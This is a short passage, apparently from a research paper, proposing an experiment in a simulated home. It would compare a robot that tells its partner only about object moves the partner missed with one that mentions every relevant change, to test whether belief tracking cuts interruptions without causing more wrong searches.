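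None of these experiments compared a robot that mentions only what its partner has missed with one that mentions everything relevant to what the partner is doing. Seo and colleagues' simulated home would be a convenient place to make this comparison. Some objects would move in front of the person and others while the person was in another room, and both agents would know what the person was about to fetch. If belief tracking is worth having, the agent that uses it should interrupt people less often without making them look in the wrong place more often.
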